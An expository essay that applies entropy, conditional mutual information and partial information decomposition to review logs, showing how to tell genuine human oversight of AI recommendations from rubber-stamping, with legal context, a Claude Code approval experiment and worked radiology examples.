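# Using partial information decomposition to tell human oversight from rubber-stamping

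## Rubber-stamping and the quantities used to measure it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches what an AI system produces and can step in when something looks wrong. At work, the system often makes a recommendation, a person approves or rejects it, and a log stores the result. Rubber-stamping is approving an AI's recommendation without adding any judgement of one's own. A rubber-stamped approval and a careful one leave the same log entry, so telling them apart requires looking at the pattern across many decisions.

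Partial information decomposition (PID), a method from information theory, is one candidate tool for telling human oversight from rubber-stamping. With two sources, it splits the information they give about a target into a part unique to each source, a redundant part that either source gives alone, and a synergistic part that only the two together give. If the sources are the AI's recommendation and the person's decision, and the target is the correct answer, the split might show what the person contributed. PID builds on older quantities (entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information), which are already enough for a good part of this analysis.

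### An approval record from Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company thinks many users click by reflex. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The search company Perplexity has raised the same worry, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

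The 97% figure does not establish any of this. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful person would also approve. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects only the dangerous commands approves 99.9% of prompts, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. That difference of 0.1 percentage points is too small to distinguish from rejections that have nothing to do with danger, such as a user changing their mind.

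Anthropic also ran an experiment, which provides much better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, an automated classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had let through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

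Readers have reason to discount the comparison a little, because Anthropic was arguing for a product change and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at stake. The announcement also gives no matching figure for harmless commands, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, the 13.6% is evidence about scrutiny because the experimenters knew which answer was right. The 97% approval rate is not, since users with the same rate could have caught nine dangerous commands in ten.

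A low approval rate would not have shown whether the oversight was real either. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and interprets this as closer scrutiny. That may be right, but a plan is also easier to dislike, and a user can reject one out of taste. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues more generally that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, and asks auditors to combine such rates with reviews of individual cases.

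The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, has the same defect. If a system is right 95% of the time, a flawless reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, and so does a reviewer who arbitrarily overturns every twentieth recommendation.

### What law and research ask of an overseer

The distinction matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation cannot avoid this rule just by adding a human reviewer. According to the European guidelines on the article, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone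 routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Spanish authority adds that reviewers need the means to use that authority, including time. A reviewer with a hundred reports of a hundred pages each to read in a day would have to read 21 pages a minute. The UK regulator gives a hiring example in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager's involvement is meaningful when they weigh up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but not when they reject another candidate with a click because an automated process gave a low score.

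The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output), override an output and halt the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately, but a record of both sign-offs does not show that either person examined the match.

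These duties are not yet binding. An amending law postponed them from August 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

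Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act's wording will do much to prevent rubber-stamping. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a reviewer who knows about the bias may still have to read 21 pages a minute.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why including a person in a process guarantees so little. They distinguish two causal positions that the person can occupy. A human "in the loop" is a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human "on the loop" is a switch, who can prevent, change or override the output of a process that runs by default. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even when it becomes routine. Claude Code's permission prompts were also gates, since the command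 waited for a click.

A rubber-stamper is causally necessary for every decision, because nothing happens without the click. Being necessary in this way is therefore no evidence of judgement. Baum and Laux likewise argue that someone who must click "approve" each time, but does so without genuine judgement, has not become an overseer. They conclude that the wording of Article 22 accepts a perfunctory approval step, while Article 14 requires a human who can actually change the outcome. That seems right on the wording alone, though the guidelines narrow the gap by asking for actual influence.

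*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions, all of which an effective overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. Fitting intentions are intentions to do the job properly. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, and all four come in degrees.

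Oversight can fail on any of these conditions. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, collects examples. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, which took away the advisers' causal power. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for intimate partner violence, so they lacked epistemic access. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme passed automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume, so their intentions no longer fitted the role. To illustrate a failure of self-control, Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous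 vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The testers whose refusals fell from 17% to 5% seem closest to this last example.

These failures can all look the same in a log, as a long column of approvals. A measure computed from the log can at best detect that some part of the chain failed, and an auditor has to find out which part.

### One scan, four variables

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute bleeding. A radiologist reviews the output and makes the diagnosis. If we reduce this to a yes-or-no question, each scan involves four variables.

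- Y is the correct answer: whether the patient really has a bleed, as later scans or an expert panel establish it.
- A is the AI's recommendation: flag or no flag.
- H is the radiologist's own judgement before seeing A.
- D is the final decision in the signed report.

The review log records these values over many scans. Nearly every log has A and D. Y is often known only later, and for some decisions it is never known. For example, nobody learns how a rejected job applicant would have performed. The log has H only if the workflow requires the radiologist to commit to a reading before the flag appears.

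The order matters because a judgement recorded after the AI's recommendation is already partly shaped by it. TechDispatch describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly on the cases where the suggestion was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists known remedies, including having reviewers make an independent judgement before they see the recommendation and asking them to document why they agree as well as why they disagree.

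### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable is the average surprise of its values, where a rare value surprises more than a common one. Textbooks write it as H, but H already stands for the human's judgement, so Ent will do here:

Ent(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A log in which 97% of entries read "approve" has an entropy of 0.19 bit per entry.

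That last number is an upper limit, because an entry cannot carry more information, on average, than its own entropy. A log with 97% approvals therefore carries at most a fifth of a bit per decision about whether the command was dangerous, however carefully the users looked. For the plan dialogues, with 39% rejections, the limit is 0.96 bit. How close the decisions come to the limit depends on how they correspond to the truth.

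Mutual information measures that. Write Ent(Y|A) for the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once A is known. Then

I(Y;A) = Ent(Y) − Ent(Y|A)

or, written out in probabilities,

I(Y;A) = Σ p(y,a) log₂ [ p(y,a) / (p(y) p(a)) ]

The mutual information between A and Y is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and it is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about A by the same amount.

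Suppose that 50 of 100 scans show a bleed. A real hospital would see far fewer bleeds, but equal numbers keep the arithmetic short. The AI is right on 80 scans, misses 10 bleeds and raises 10 false alarms. Before anyone looks at the flag, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. The odds of a bleed are 40 to 10 after a flag and 10 to 40 after no flag. Either way the split is 80/20, which has an entropy of 0.72 bit, so I(Y;A) is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bit.

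Using I(Y;D) to measure the radiologist's contribution would give a rubber-stamper full credit for the AI's work. A radiologist who signs whatever the AI proposes has D equal to A on every scan, so I(Y;D) equals I(Y;A), which is 0.28 bit.

### Added information

The repair is to hold A fixed. Conditional mutual information asks how much D tells about Y to someone who already knows A:

I(Y;D|A) = Ent(Y|A) − Ent(Y|A,D)

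In probabilities, this is

I(Y;D|A) = Σ p(y,d,a) log₂ [ p(y,d|a) / (p(y|a) p(d|a)) ]

We call this quantity the added information. To compute it, we separate the flagged scans from the unflagged ones, measure how much knowing D reduces the uncertainty about Y within each group, and average the two results, weighted by group size. For the rubber-stamper, D never varies within a group, so knowing it does not reduce the uncertainty, and the added information is 0.

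Suppose a radiologist corrects half of the AI's 20 errors, five in each pile, and changes nothing else. The flagged pile holds 40 bleeds and 10 false alarms, so its uncertainty starts at 0.72 bit. The radiologist correctly overrules the flag on five of its scans, which leaves no uncertainty about those five. The other 45 scans still include five false alarms. An error rate of one in nine gives an entropy of 0.50 bit, and these scans make up nine tenths of the pile, so they contribute 0.45 bit. The pile's uncertainty has fallen from 0.72 to 0.45 bit, a gain of 0.27 bit. The unflagged pile works the same way.

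Here is that radiologist beside three others who review the same 100 scans. Everyone who overrides does so ten times, five in each pile.

| What the radiologist does | Decisions matching the AI | Correct decisions | Added information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every recommendation | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Overrides 10 scans the AI had wrong | 90 | 90 | 0.27 |
| Overrides 10 scans without regard to the truth (8 the AI had right, 2 it had wrong) | 90 | 74 | 0 |
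| Overrides 10 scans the AI had right | 90 | 70 | 0.03 |

The agreement rate does not distinguish between the last three reviewers. Added information clearly identifies the useful reviewer, and it is zero for both the whimsical reviewer and the rubber-stamper. This seems fair, since neither adds any knowledge of the patient to the report.

The radiologist in the bottom row makes the results worse but still scores above zero, because mutual information counts any reliable relation to the truth, including being reliably wrong. Someone who knew about this habit could improve accuracy by reversing those ten overrides. Added information therefore has to be used alongside accuracy and cannot replace it. It also doesn't measure consequences, so a missed bleed and a false alarm can lower it by the same number of bits. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, assess effectiveness by the reduction in the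 likelihood and severity of harm.

The legal tests correspond loosely to these quantities. "Actual influence on the result" requires at least that D sometimes varies when A does not, so Ent(D|A) must be above zero. The whimsical radiologist passes that test. Reducing risk, the aim in Article 14, also requires the departures from A to follow Y. Added information cannot exceed Ent(D|A), so it is zero for a reviewer whose decision never departs from the recommendation.

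Added information can also be 0 for a reviewer who is doing the job. If the AI reads all 100 scans correctly and the radiologist checks every scan with great care, D matches A throughout. The added information must then be 0, as it was for the rubber-stamper, because no uncertainty about Y remains once A is known. Baum and Laux make this point about people who watch and deliberately do not intervene. These people change nothing in the actual output, but they would have stopped a defective one. A zero therefore counts against a reviewer only where the AI made mistakes that the reviewer could have caught. Where such mistakes are rare, an auditor can plant some, as Anthropic did with its swapped prompt.

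If the log also contains H, it can help explain why I(Y;D|A) is zero. Suppose the radiologist, reading alone, is right on 80% of scans, and their errors are independent of the AI's for bleeds and non-bleeds alike. Then I(Y;H|A) is 0.18 bit, which means that before seeing the flag, the radiologist knew something about the patients that the flag did not convey. If they then sign whatever the AI proposes, I(Y;D|A) is 0 because their decision uses none of that extra information. The problem is deference, and more training in reading scans would do little to fix it. If I(Y;H|A) is near zero instead, the radiologist's first reading added almost no information beyond the flag. The final decision can also carry more information than H did, because a flag may prompt the radiologist to look at part of the image they had skipped.

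Conditional mutual information measures added information as a single number, which combines two things an auditor might want to separate. Some of the added information may be knowledge that D carries and A lacks. The rest may be available only from A and D together, just as an override means little unless one knows what it overrode.

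## How the decomposition reads a reviewed decision

No published study seems to have applied partial information decomposition to an overseer's own record of decisions. The closest is *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), which applies it to people working with AI systems. Using it on a review log means adapting general theory, and the results depend on which variable is the target and which formula defines redundancy.

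### Four parts, three equations

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides the information that two sources provide about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. If one source copies the target and the other never varies, all the information is unique to the copy. If both sources copy the target, all of it is redundant, because either source would be enough. If the sources are two fair coin tosses and the target is whether they land differently, all of it is synergistic. Seeing one coin leaves the odds even, so the one bit of information about the target is available only from both coins together.

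Real sources mix these kinds. For the head scans, let the target be Y and let the sources be the flag A and the signed report D. Write R for the redundant part, U_A and U_D for the unique parts, and S for the synergistic part. Then

I(Y;A) = R + U_A

I(Y;D) = R + U_D

I(Y;A,D) = R + U_A + U_D + S

The last line is the information that the flag and the report give together. An auditor can compute all three left-hand sides from a log that holds Y, A and D, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying unique information* that specifying one of the parts determines the others. Most proposals specify R, with a formula called the redundancy measure.

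Before partial information decomposition, researchers often used interaction information, I(Y;D|A) − I(Y;D), which needs no extra formula. Williams and Beer showed that it equals synergy minus redundancy, S − R, so the two can cancel out. In one of their examples, the sources carry half a bit of each, and interaction information is zero.

Their own redundancy measure takes each value of the target in turn, finds which source provides less information about that value, and averages these smaller amounts. Others have since proposed rivals, and the construction can use any of them, as *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) notes. The simplest is minimum mutual information:

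R = min{ I(Y;A), I(Y;D) }

Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, showed that several proposed measures reduce to this formula when the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. Under this formula, the source that provides less information about the target has no unique information. R also does not depend on the correlation between the two sources.

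Yes-or-no decisions are not Gaussian, and Riedl and Rosas caution that the minimum mutual information formula may not be appropriate outside the Gaussian case, although it still gives an upper bound on redundancy. Neither unique part can be negative, so R cannot exceed I(Y;A) or I(Y;D). Because the equations fix S − R, the largest possible R comes with the largest possible S and the smallest possible unique parts. The formula therefore gives the lowest estimate of the unique information in the human's decisions. It's used below because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

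### Choosing the target

As Riedl and Rosas point out, the theory does not determine which variable should be the target, which should be the sources, or which redundancy measure to use. For a reviewed decision, three choices of target make sense, each suited to a different question.

| Target | Sources | Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A and H | Whose judgement moved the decision? | A, H, D |
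| Y | A and D | What did the review add about the truth? | Y, A, D |
| Y | A and H | What could the human have added? | Y, A, H |

**With target D**, the decomposition does not use the correct answer. An auditor can therefore apply it when the correct answer never becomes known, as with rejected job applicants, but it measures influence without regard to quality.

In the earlier example, the radiologist's first reading H and the AI's flag A are each right on 80% of scans, with independent errors. If the radiologist signs whatever the AI proposes, the decision D has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.904 bit is unique to A and 0.096 bit is redundant. The redundant part exists only because the first reading matches the flag on 68% of scans. If the radiologist ignores the flag and signs the first reading, the 0.904 bit is unique to H instead. If the first reading is a coin toss and the radiologist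 sticks to it, the whole bit is unique to H, which is the most influence anyone in the example has by this measure, even though half the decisions are wrong.

This version also needs H, which few logs contain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists a judgement recorded before the machine's recommendation among the conditions for effective review, and proposes tracking the share of decisions that have one. Without H, two kinds of approved mistake look the same. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) separates them by classifying decisions by whether H, A and D were each right or wrong. If H was right but A and D were wrong, it calls the pattern detrimental over-reliance and associates it with automation bias. If all three were wrong, it calls the pattern detrimental reliance and associates it with complacency.

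Neuroscientists have worked on a problem with nearly the same structure. An animal sees a stimulus, researchers record some of its brain activity, and the animal makes a choice. In *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) wanted to know how much of the stimulus information in the recorded activity the animal uses. They first decompose the information that two sources, the stimulus and the activity, carry about the choice. The part unique to the activity reflects things unrelated to the stimulus, such as attention or a habitual bias. The part unique to the stimulus is information that bears on the choice but is missing from the recorded activity.

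For a review log, the stimulus corresponds to Y, the recorded activity to H and the choice to D. The radiologist's habits would appear as information unique to H, and knowledge that reached the report through the AI's flag could appear as unique to Y. To measure the information that passes from stimulus through activity to choice, Pica and colleagues compute two amounts of redundant information and keep the smaller. One is the information that the stimulus and the activity share about the choice, and the other is the information that the activity and the choice share about the stimulus. They tested this "intersection information" on a simulated brain in which a recorded signal and a bypass signal both fed the choice. The measure rose as the recorded signal gained weight relative to the bypass signal.

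Intersection information can be positive even for a rubber-stamper, so a positive value doesn't show an auditor that the radiologist's knowledge reached the report. With the accuracies above and the redundancy measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, which the neuroscientists used, the intersection information between Y, H and D is 0.096 bit, even though the first reading had no effect on the report. H and D overlap because both track the patient's condition. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables*, a companion paper by Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), states in a footnote that PID quantifies statistical dependence and not causation. For a reviewed decision, the calculation has to include at least A, because information about Y can reach D through A without passing through the reviewer.

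The version with **target Y and sources A and D** matches the purpose of oversight most closely, because it shows whether the signed report contains any information about the patient that the flag did not. It does not need H, so it can be computed from an ordinary log once the correct answers are known. The four reviewer examples below all use it.

**Target Y, sources A and H.** With the first reading in place of the final decision, the decomposition measures what the review could have added rather than what it did add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this kind of potential. It defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could achieve by using it. The loss can be anything from the number of errors to the cost of treatment. For a yes-or-no question under log loss,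 which penalises a forecast more the less probability it gave to the true answer, the value of a signal equals its mutual information with Y.

The original analysis mainly concerns what the AI adds to a human's decision, which depends on the AI's extra information minus a penalty for using it badly. Oversight instead concerns what the human adds to the AI. Under log loss, the value of the human's first reading to someone who already has the AI's recommendation is I(Y;H|A). This value was 0.18 bit for the radiologist who then deferred to the AI.

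The auditor can compare this potential, I(Y;H|A), with the added information, I(Y;D|A). If the reviewer forms D from only H and A, the added information cannot exceed the potential, because D contains no information about Y that was not already in H and A. An excess in the log beyond sampling error suggests that the reviewer learned something after recording the first judgement.

### What follows without a redundancy measure

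Take target Y with sources A and D again, and subtract the equation for I(Y;A) from the equation for I(Y;A,D). The redundant part and the part unique to A cancel:

I(Y;A,D) − I(Y;A) = U_D + S

The chain rule of information theory says that the left-hand side is I(Y;D|A). What two sources reveal together, minus what one reveals alone, is what the other adds. So

I(Y;D|A) = U_D + S

The added information is the unique part of D plus the synergistic part. Williams and Beer (2011) derived the general form of this result in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*. They explain that conditioning on a source removes the information the sources share and adds the information available only from the sources together.

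The derivation uses no redundancy measure, so two auditors who disagree about how to define redundant information must still agree on the sum U_D + S, provided that both accept the three equations. The identity does not apply to information measures that don't satisfy those equations. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018), for example, separates a similar quantity into an intrinsic and a synergistic flow without requiring the flows to add up to any particular sum, and notes that its intrinsic measure cannot serve as unique information within a PID.

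Conditional mutual information, a standard quantity that long predates PID, is enough to determine whether the reviewer added any information about the truth. This settles a large part of the oversight question. The decomposition can only describe what kind of information the reviewer added.

PID isn't needed to detect pure rubber-stamping, because I(Y;D|A) gives the same answer with less work and no dispute about definitions. If this added information is zero, its two parts, the information unique to D and the synergy, must also be zero, since neither can be negative. The remaining parts follow from the equations: R equals I(Y;D), and U_A equals I(Y;A) minus R. PID is useful only when the added information is above zero and the auditor wants to know whether a reader can get it from the signed report alone, as when it is unique to D, or needs the flag as well, as when it is synergistic.

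### Four reviewers of the same AI

In a numerical example of the split, four reviewers each handle 1,000 scans with the same AI as before. Half the scans show a bleed. The AI is right on 800 and wrong on 200. Its errors and the reviewers' overrides are both spread evenly over bleeds and non-bleeds.

- The copier signs every recommendation.
- The whimsical reviewer overrides 10% of recommendations at random, which means 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones.
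- The careful reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations and 2.5% of the right ones, which means 80 wrong ones and 20 right ones.
- The suspicious reviewer overrides 50% of the wrong recommendations and 12.5% of the right ones, which means 100 of each.

The careful reviewer's case illustrates the calculation. Someone who has seen only the flag, and not the report, faces an error rate of 20%, which has an entropy of 0.722 bit. The careful reviewer agrees with the AI on 900 scans, of which 780 are right and 120 wrong, an error rate of 13.3% with an entropy of 0.567 bit. The other 100 scans are overrides, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, with an entropy of 0.722 bit. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.567 + 0.1 × 0.722 = 0.582 bit, so the added information is 0.722 − 0.582 = 0.140 bit.

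Splitting this figure requires the mutual information between Y and each source. I(Y;A) is 0.278 bit, which was rounded to 0.28 earlier. The careful reviewer's final decisions are right on 780 + 80 = 860 scans, so the error rate is 14%. That error rate has an entropy of 0.584 bit, which gives I(Y;D) = 0.416 bit. Minimum mutual information sets R to the smaller of the two values, 0.278 bit. The part unique to D is then 0.416 − 0.278 = 0.138 bit, and the remaining 0.002 bit of the added information is synergistic.

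The same steps for all four reviewers give these results, with information in bits:

| Reviewer | Agrees with AI | Accuracy | R | U_A | U_D | S | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 80% | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whimsical | 90% | 74% | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 90% | 86% | 0.278 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.002 | 0.140 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 80% | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

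The whimsical reviewer again adds nothing. The 0.105 bit unique to A is information about the patients that was in the AI's flag but is missing from the signed report. This loss also shows up as lower accuracy.

Almost all the information the careful reviewer adds is in the unique part. Someone who received only the signed reports would get nearly all of it, and would gain very little from also seeing the flags.

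The suspicious reviewer examined the recommendations and caught half of the AI's mistakes, more than the careful reviewer did, but also changed 100 correct recommendations to wrong ones. This brought the final accuracy back to 80%. The signed reports are exactly as informative as the flags, and the unique part is zero. An auditor who measures human contribution by unique information would see no difference between this reviewer and the copier.

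When both answers are equally likely and errors fall evenly on them, the mutual information between a decision and the truth depends only on the decision's accuracy. If the AI and the reviewer both do better than chance, the reviewer's unique information, U_D, is above zero when the reviewer's final decisions are more accurate than the AI's recommendations, and zero otherwise. Its size, in bits, depends only on those two accuracies, so the auditor could have learned the same thing by comparing 86% with 80%.

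The suspicious reviewer's unique information is also zero under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, so the zero doesn't depend on using minimum mutual information. By that definition, D has unique information about Y, relative to A, only if there is some decision problem in which a person who sees only D can do better than a person who sees only A. The suspicious reviewer's reports have the same error rates as the AI's flags, both on bleeds and on non-bleeds, so a doctor who had to rely on one of them alone would do equally well with either, whatever the stakes. Neither source can therefore have unique information, and everything the pair adds must be synergistic.

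By the same reasoning, the radiologist whose independent first reading is right as often as the AI has no unique information either. All of the 0.18 bit that the first reading could add to the flag is synergistic. A low unique part is no evidence that a person merely followed the AI, because "unique" in PID does not mean "independently arrived at".

### What the suspicious reviewer's information is worth

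The suspicious reviewer's 0.087 bit comes from whether the reviewer agrees with the recommendation. A recommendation is right 87.5% of the time when this reviewer confirms it and 50% of the time when the reviewer overrides it, compared with 80% overall. The information is synergistic because a reader needs both A and D to tell whether the reviewer confirmed or overrode the recommendation.

Adding the suspicious reviewer's decision D to the recommendation A cannot raise the accuracy of a plain yes-or-no answer. For confirmed recommendations, the best guess is the answer both sources give, and for overridden ones, neither guess is better than the other, so the best possible accuracy is still 80%. In the terms of Amin and colleagues, this reviewer's decisions have a marginal value of zero when the loss counts errors and 0.087 bit under log loss. Neither loss is correct in general, but a hospital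 that acts on every report and treats all errors alike gains nothing from this reviewer.

A hospital with other stakes may gain a good deal from combining the flag and the review. Suppose a surgeon operates only when the probability of a bleed exceeds 85%. A flag alone puts the probability at 80%, as does a signed report alone, so neither would lead to an operation. A flag that the suspicious reviewer has confirmed raises it to 87.5%, so the surgeon operates. Amin and colleagues use a similar example, a rare disease with a high threshold for treatment, to show that a signal can be worth far more in combination than alone.

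The overrides also help show what to check again. The suspicious reviewer's 200 overridden scans contain 100 of the AI's 200 mistakes, while a random sample of 200 scans from the copier's log would contain about 40. If a second radiologist re-read the overridden scans and got every one right, accuracy would rise to 90%. So the suspicious reviewer is not a rubber-stamper, and the zero in the unique column is misleading on that point. But in many workflows the override is final, and patients then fare no better on average than they would under the copier.

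Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, where they look for steps in a language model's reasoning that only repeat earlier ones. Such a step has no unique or synergistic information about the final answer, just as the copier's decisions have none about the truth. Their repetition index takes the redundant information and subtracts the larger of the unique and synergistic information, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. A step that matters only in combination with earlier steps therefore scores as less repetitive. On a dataset with labelled repetitions, the index was over 10 percentage points more accurate at identifying repetitive steps than measures based on text similarity or information gain.

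An auditor needs to subtract the synergistic part to assess the suspicious reviewer, but the index would not work on review logs without changes. With the constant set to 1, the copier scores 0.278, the suspicious reviewer 0.191, the whimsical reviewer 0.173 and the careful reviewer 0.140. The whimsical reviewer, who adds nothing, would look less like a rubber-stamper than the suspicious one, because random overrides lower the redundant part and therefore the score.

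### How bookkeeping moves information between the parts

The sum of the unique and synergistic parts is stable, but the division between them can depend on details unrelated to the reviewer, such as which variable serves as the target. Williams and Beer give an example in which two sources carry a third of a bit of synergistic information about a target, but none when the target and one of the sources swap places. Pica and colleagues showed for three-variable systems that when a source and the target swap places, any loss in the synergistic part is matched by an equal gain in the unique part, and vice versa.

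For the careful reviewer, the choice of target greatly changes the decomposition. When the target is the truth Y and the sources are the recommendation A and the decision D, D adds 0.140 bit of information about Y beyond what A provides, and 0.138 bit of that is unique to D. When D is the target and A and Y are the sources, Y adds the same 0.140 bit about D beyond what A provides, because conditional mutual information is symmetric. But under minimum mutual information, all of it is synergistic, because A provides more information about D (0.531 bit) than Y does (0.416 bit). A statement such as "the human's contribution was mostly unique" therefore means little unless it names the target.

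How the log records the reviewer's response matters just as much. Many systems record a click, "approve" or "override", instead of the resulting decision. The careful reviewer overrides 10% of the scans with a bleed and 10% of those without, so the click alone carries no information about whether there is a bleed. If an auditor uses the click in place of D, the unique and redundant parts are both zero and the full 0.140 bit becomes synergistic, under every redundancy measure that keeps the three equations and allows no negative parts. Williams and Beer describe the same structure in a simulated process where one variable determines whether another stays as it is or switches. The first variable's influence is purely synergistic, because knowing that the second one switches doesn't reveal its new state unless its starting state is also known.

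An auditor working from clicks should therefore reconstruct each final decision from the click and the recommendation before computing the parts. The added information is 0.140 bit whether it is computed from clicks or from final decisions, because either one can be recovered from the other once the recommendation is known.

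## Competing definitions of unique, redundant and synergistic information

The results for the four reviewers came from minimum mutual information, one formula among many. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. The choice of formula affects ordinary review logs as well as the toy examples that much of the dispute concerns. For one reviewer described below, the share of the added information that is unique to the signed reports is 0% under one formula, 44% under another and 100% under a third.

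### How much room the equations leave

The three equations leave one number open, and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives it a convenient form. The data fix the difference between redundancy R and synergy S. The paper starts from the smallest non-negative R and S with that difference, at least one of which is zero. Any other decomposition without negative parts adds the same number of bits, called the overlap, to both R and S and subtracts it from both unique parts. The unique parts are largest when the overlap is zero. Minimum mutual information gives the largest possible overlap.

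For the signed report D, with target Y and the recommendation A as the other source, the limits on the unique part are

max{ 0, I(Y;D) − I(Y;A) } ≤ U_D ≤ min{ I(Y;D), I(Y;D|A) }

The careful reviewer's unique information must lie between 0.138 and 0.140 bit, so the choice among these formulas makes no practical difference. For the suspicious reviewer, who corrected as many recommendations as they spoiled, it can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.087 bit. The upper limit is all the information that reviewer added, and the earlier table shows the lower limit.

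### The same amount or the same content

Williams and Beer's own formula, known as I_min, starts from how much a source tells about each particular answer. For the recommendation A and an answer y, this is

I(Y=y; A) = Σ_a p(a|y) log₂ [ p(y|a) / p(y) ]

The formula takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts for each answer and averages the results:

R = Σ_y p(y) min{ I(Y=y; A), I(Y=y; D) }

The idea is that redundant information should be available from either source, whatever the answer is. Minimum mutual information is cruder because it averages each source's information over the answers before taking a single minimum.

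Both formulas compare amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same. Suppose each scan raises two unrelated questions, whether there is a bleed and whether there is a fracture, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The AI detects only bleeds and the human detects only fractures, both without error. The target is the pair of answers, so each source supplies one bit, with no overlap. Yet I_min and minimum mutual information both give one redundant bit, one synergistic bit and no unique information. An auditor who relied on either formula would conclude that the human had contributed nothing of their own, even though only the human detected the fractures.

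According to Liardi et al., Harder et al. raised this objection soon after I_min appeared. Harder et al. proposed that when the target is a copy of both sources, the redundant information should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here. Many later formulas satisfy this requirement, called the identity property.

Another defect of minimum mutual information is that it maximizes the synergistic part by maximizing the overlap. Van Santen and colleagues simulated about 600 cases in which two sources each shift the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome without interacting. In 86% of them, the synergistic part exceeded 1% of the total under this formula. In 46%, R was at least as large as S, so the whole synergistic part came from the convention of maximizing overlap. A large synergistic part under this formula is therefore weak evidence that a human and an AI complement each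 other.

### Simulating one source from another

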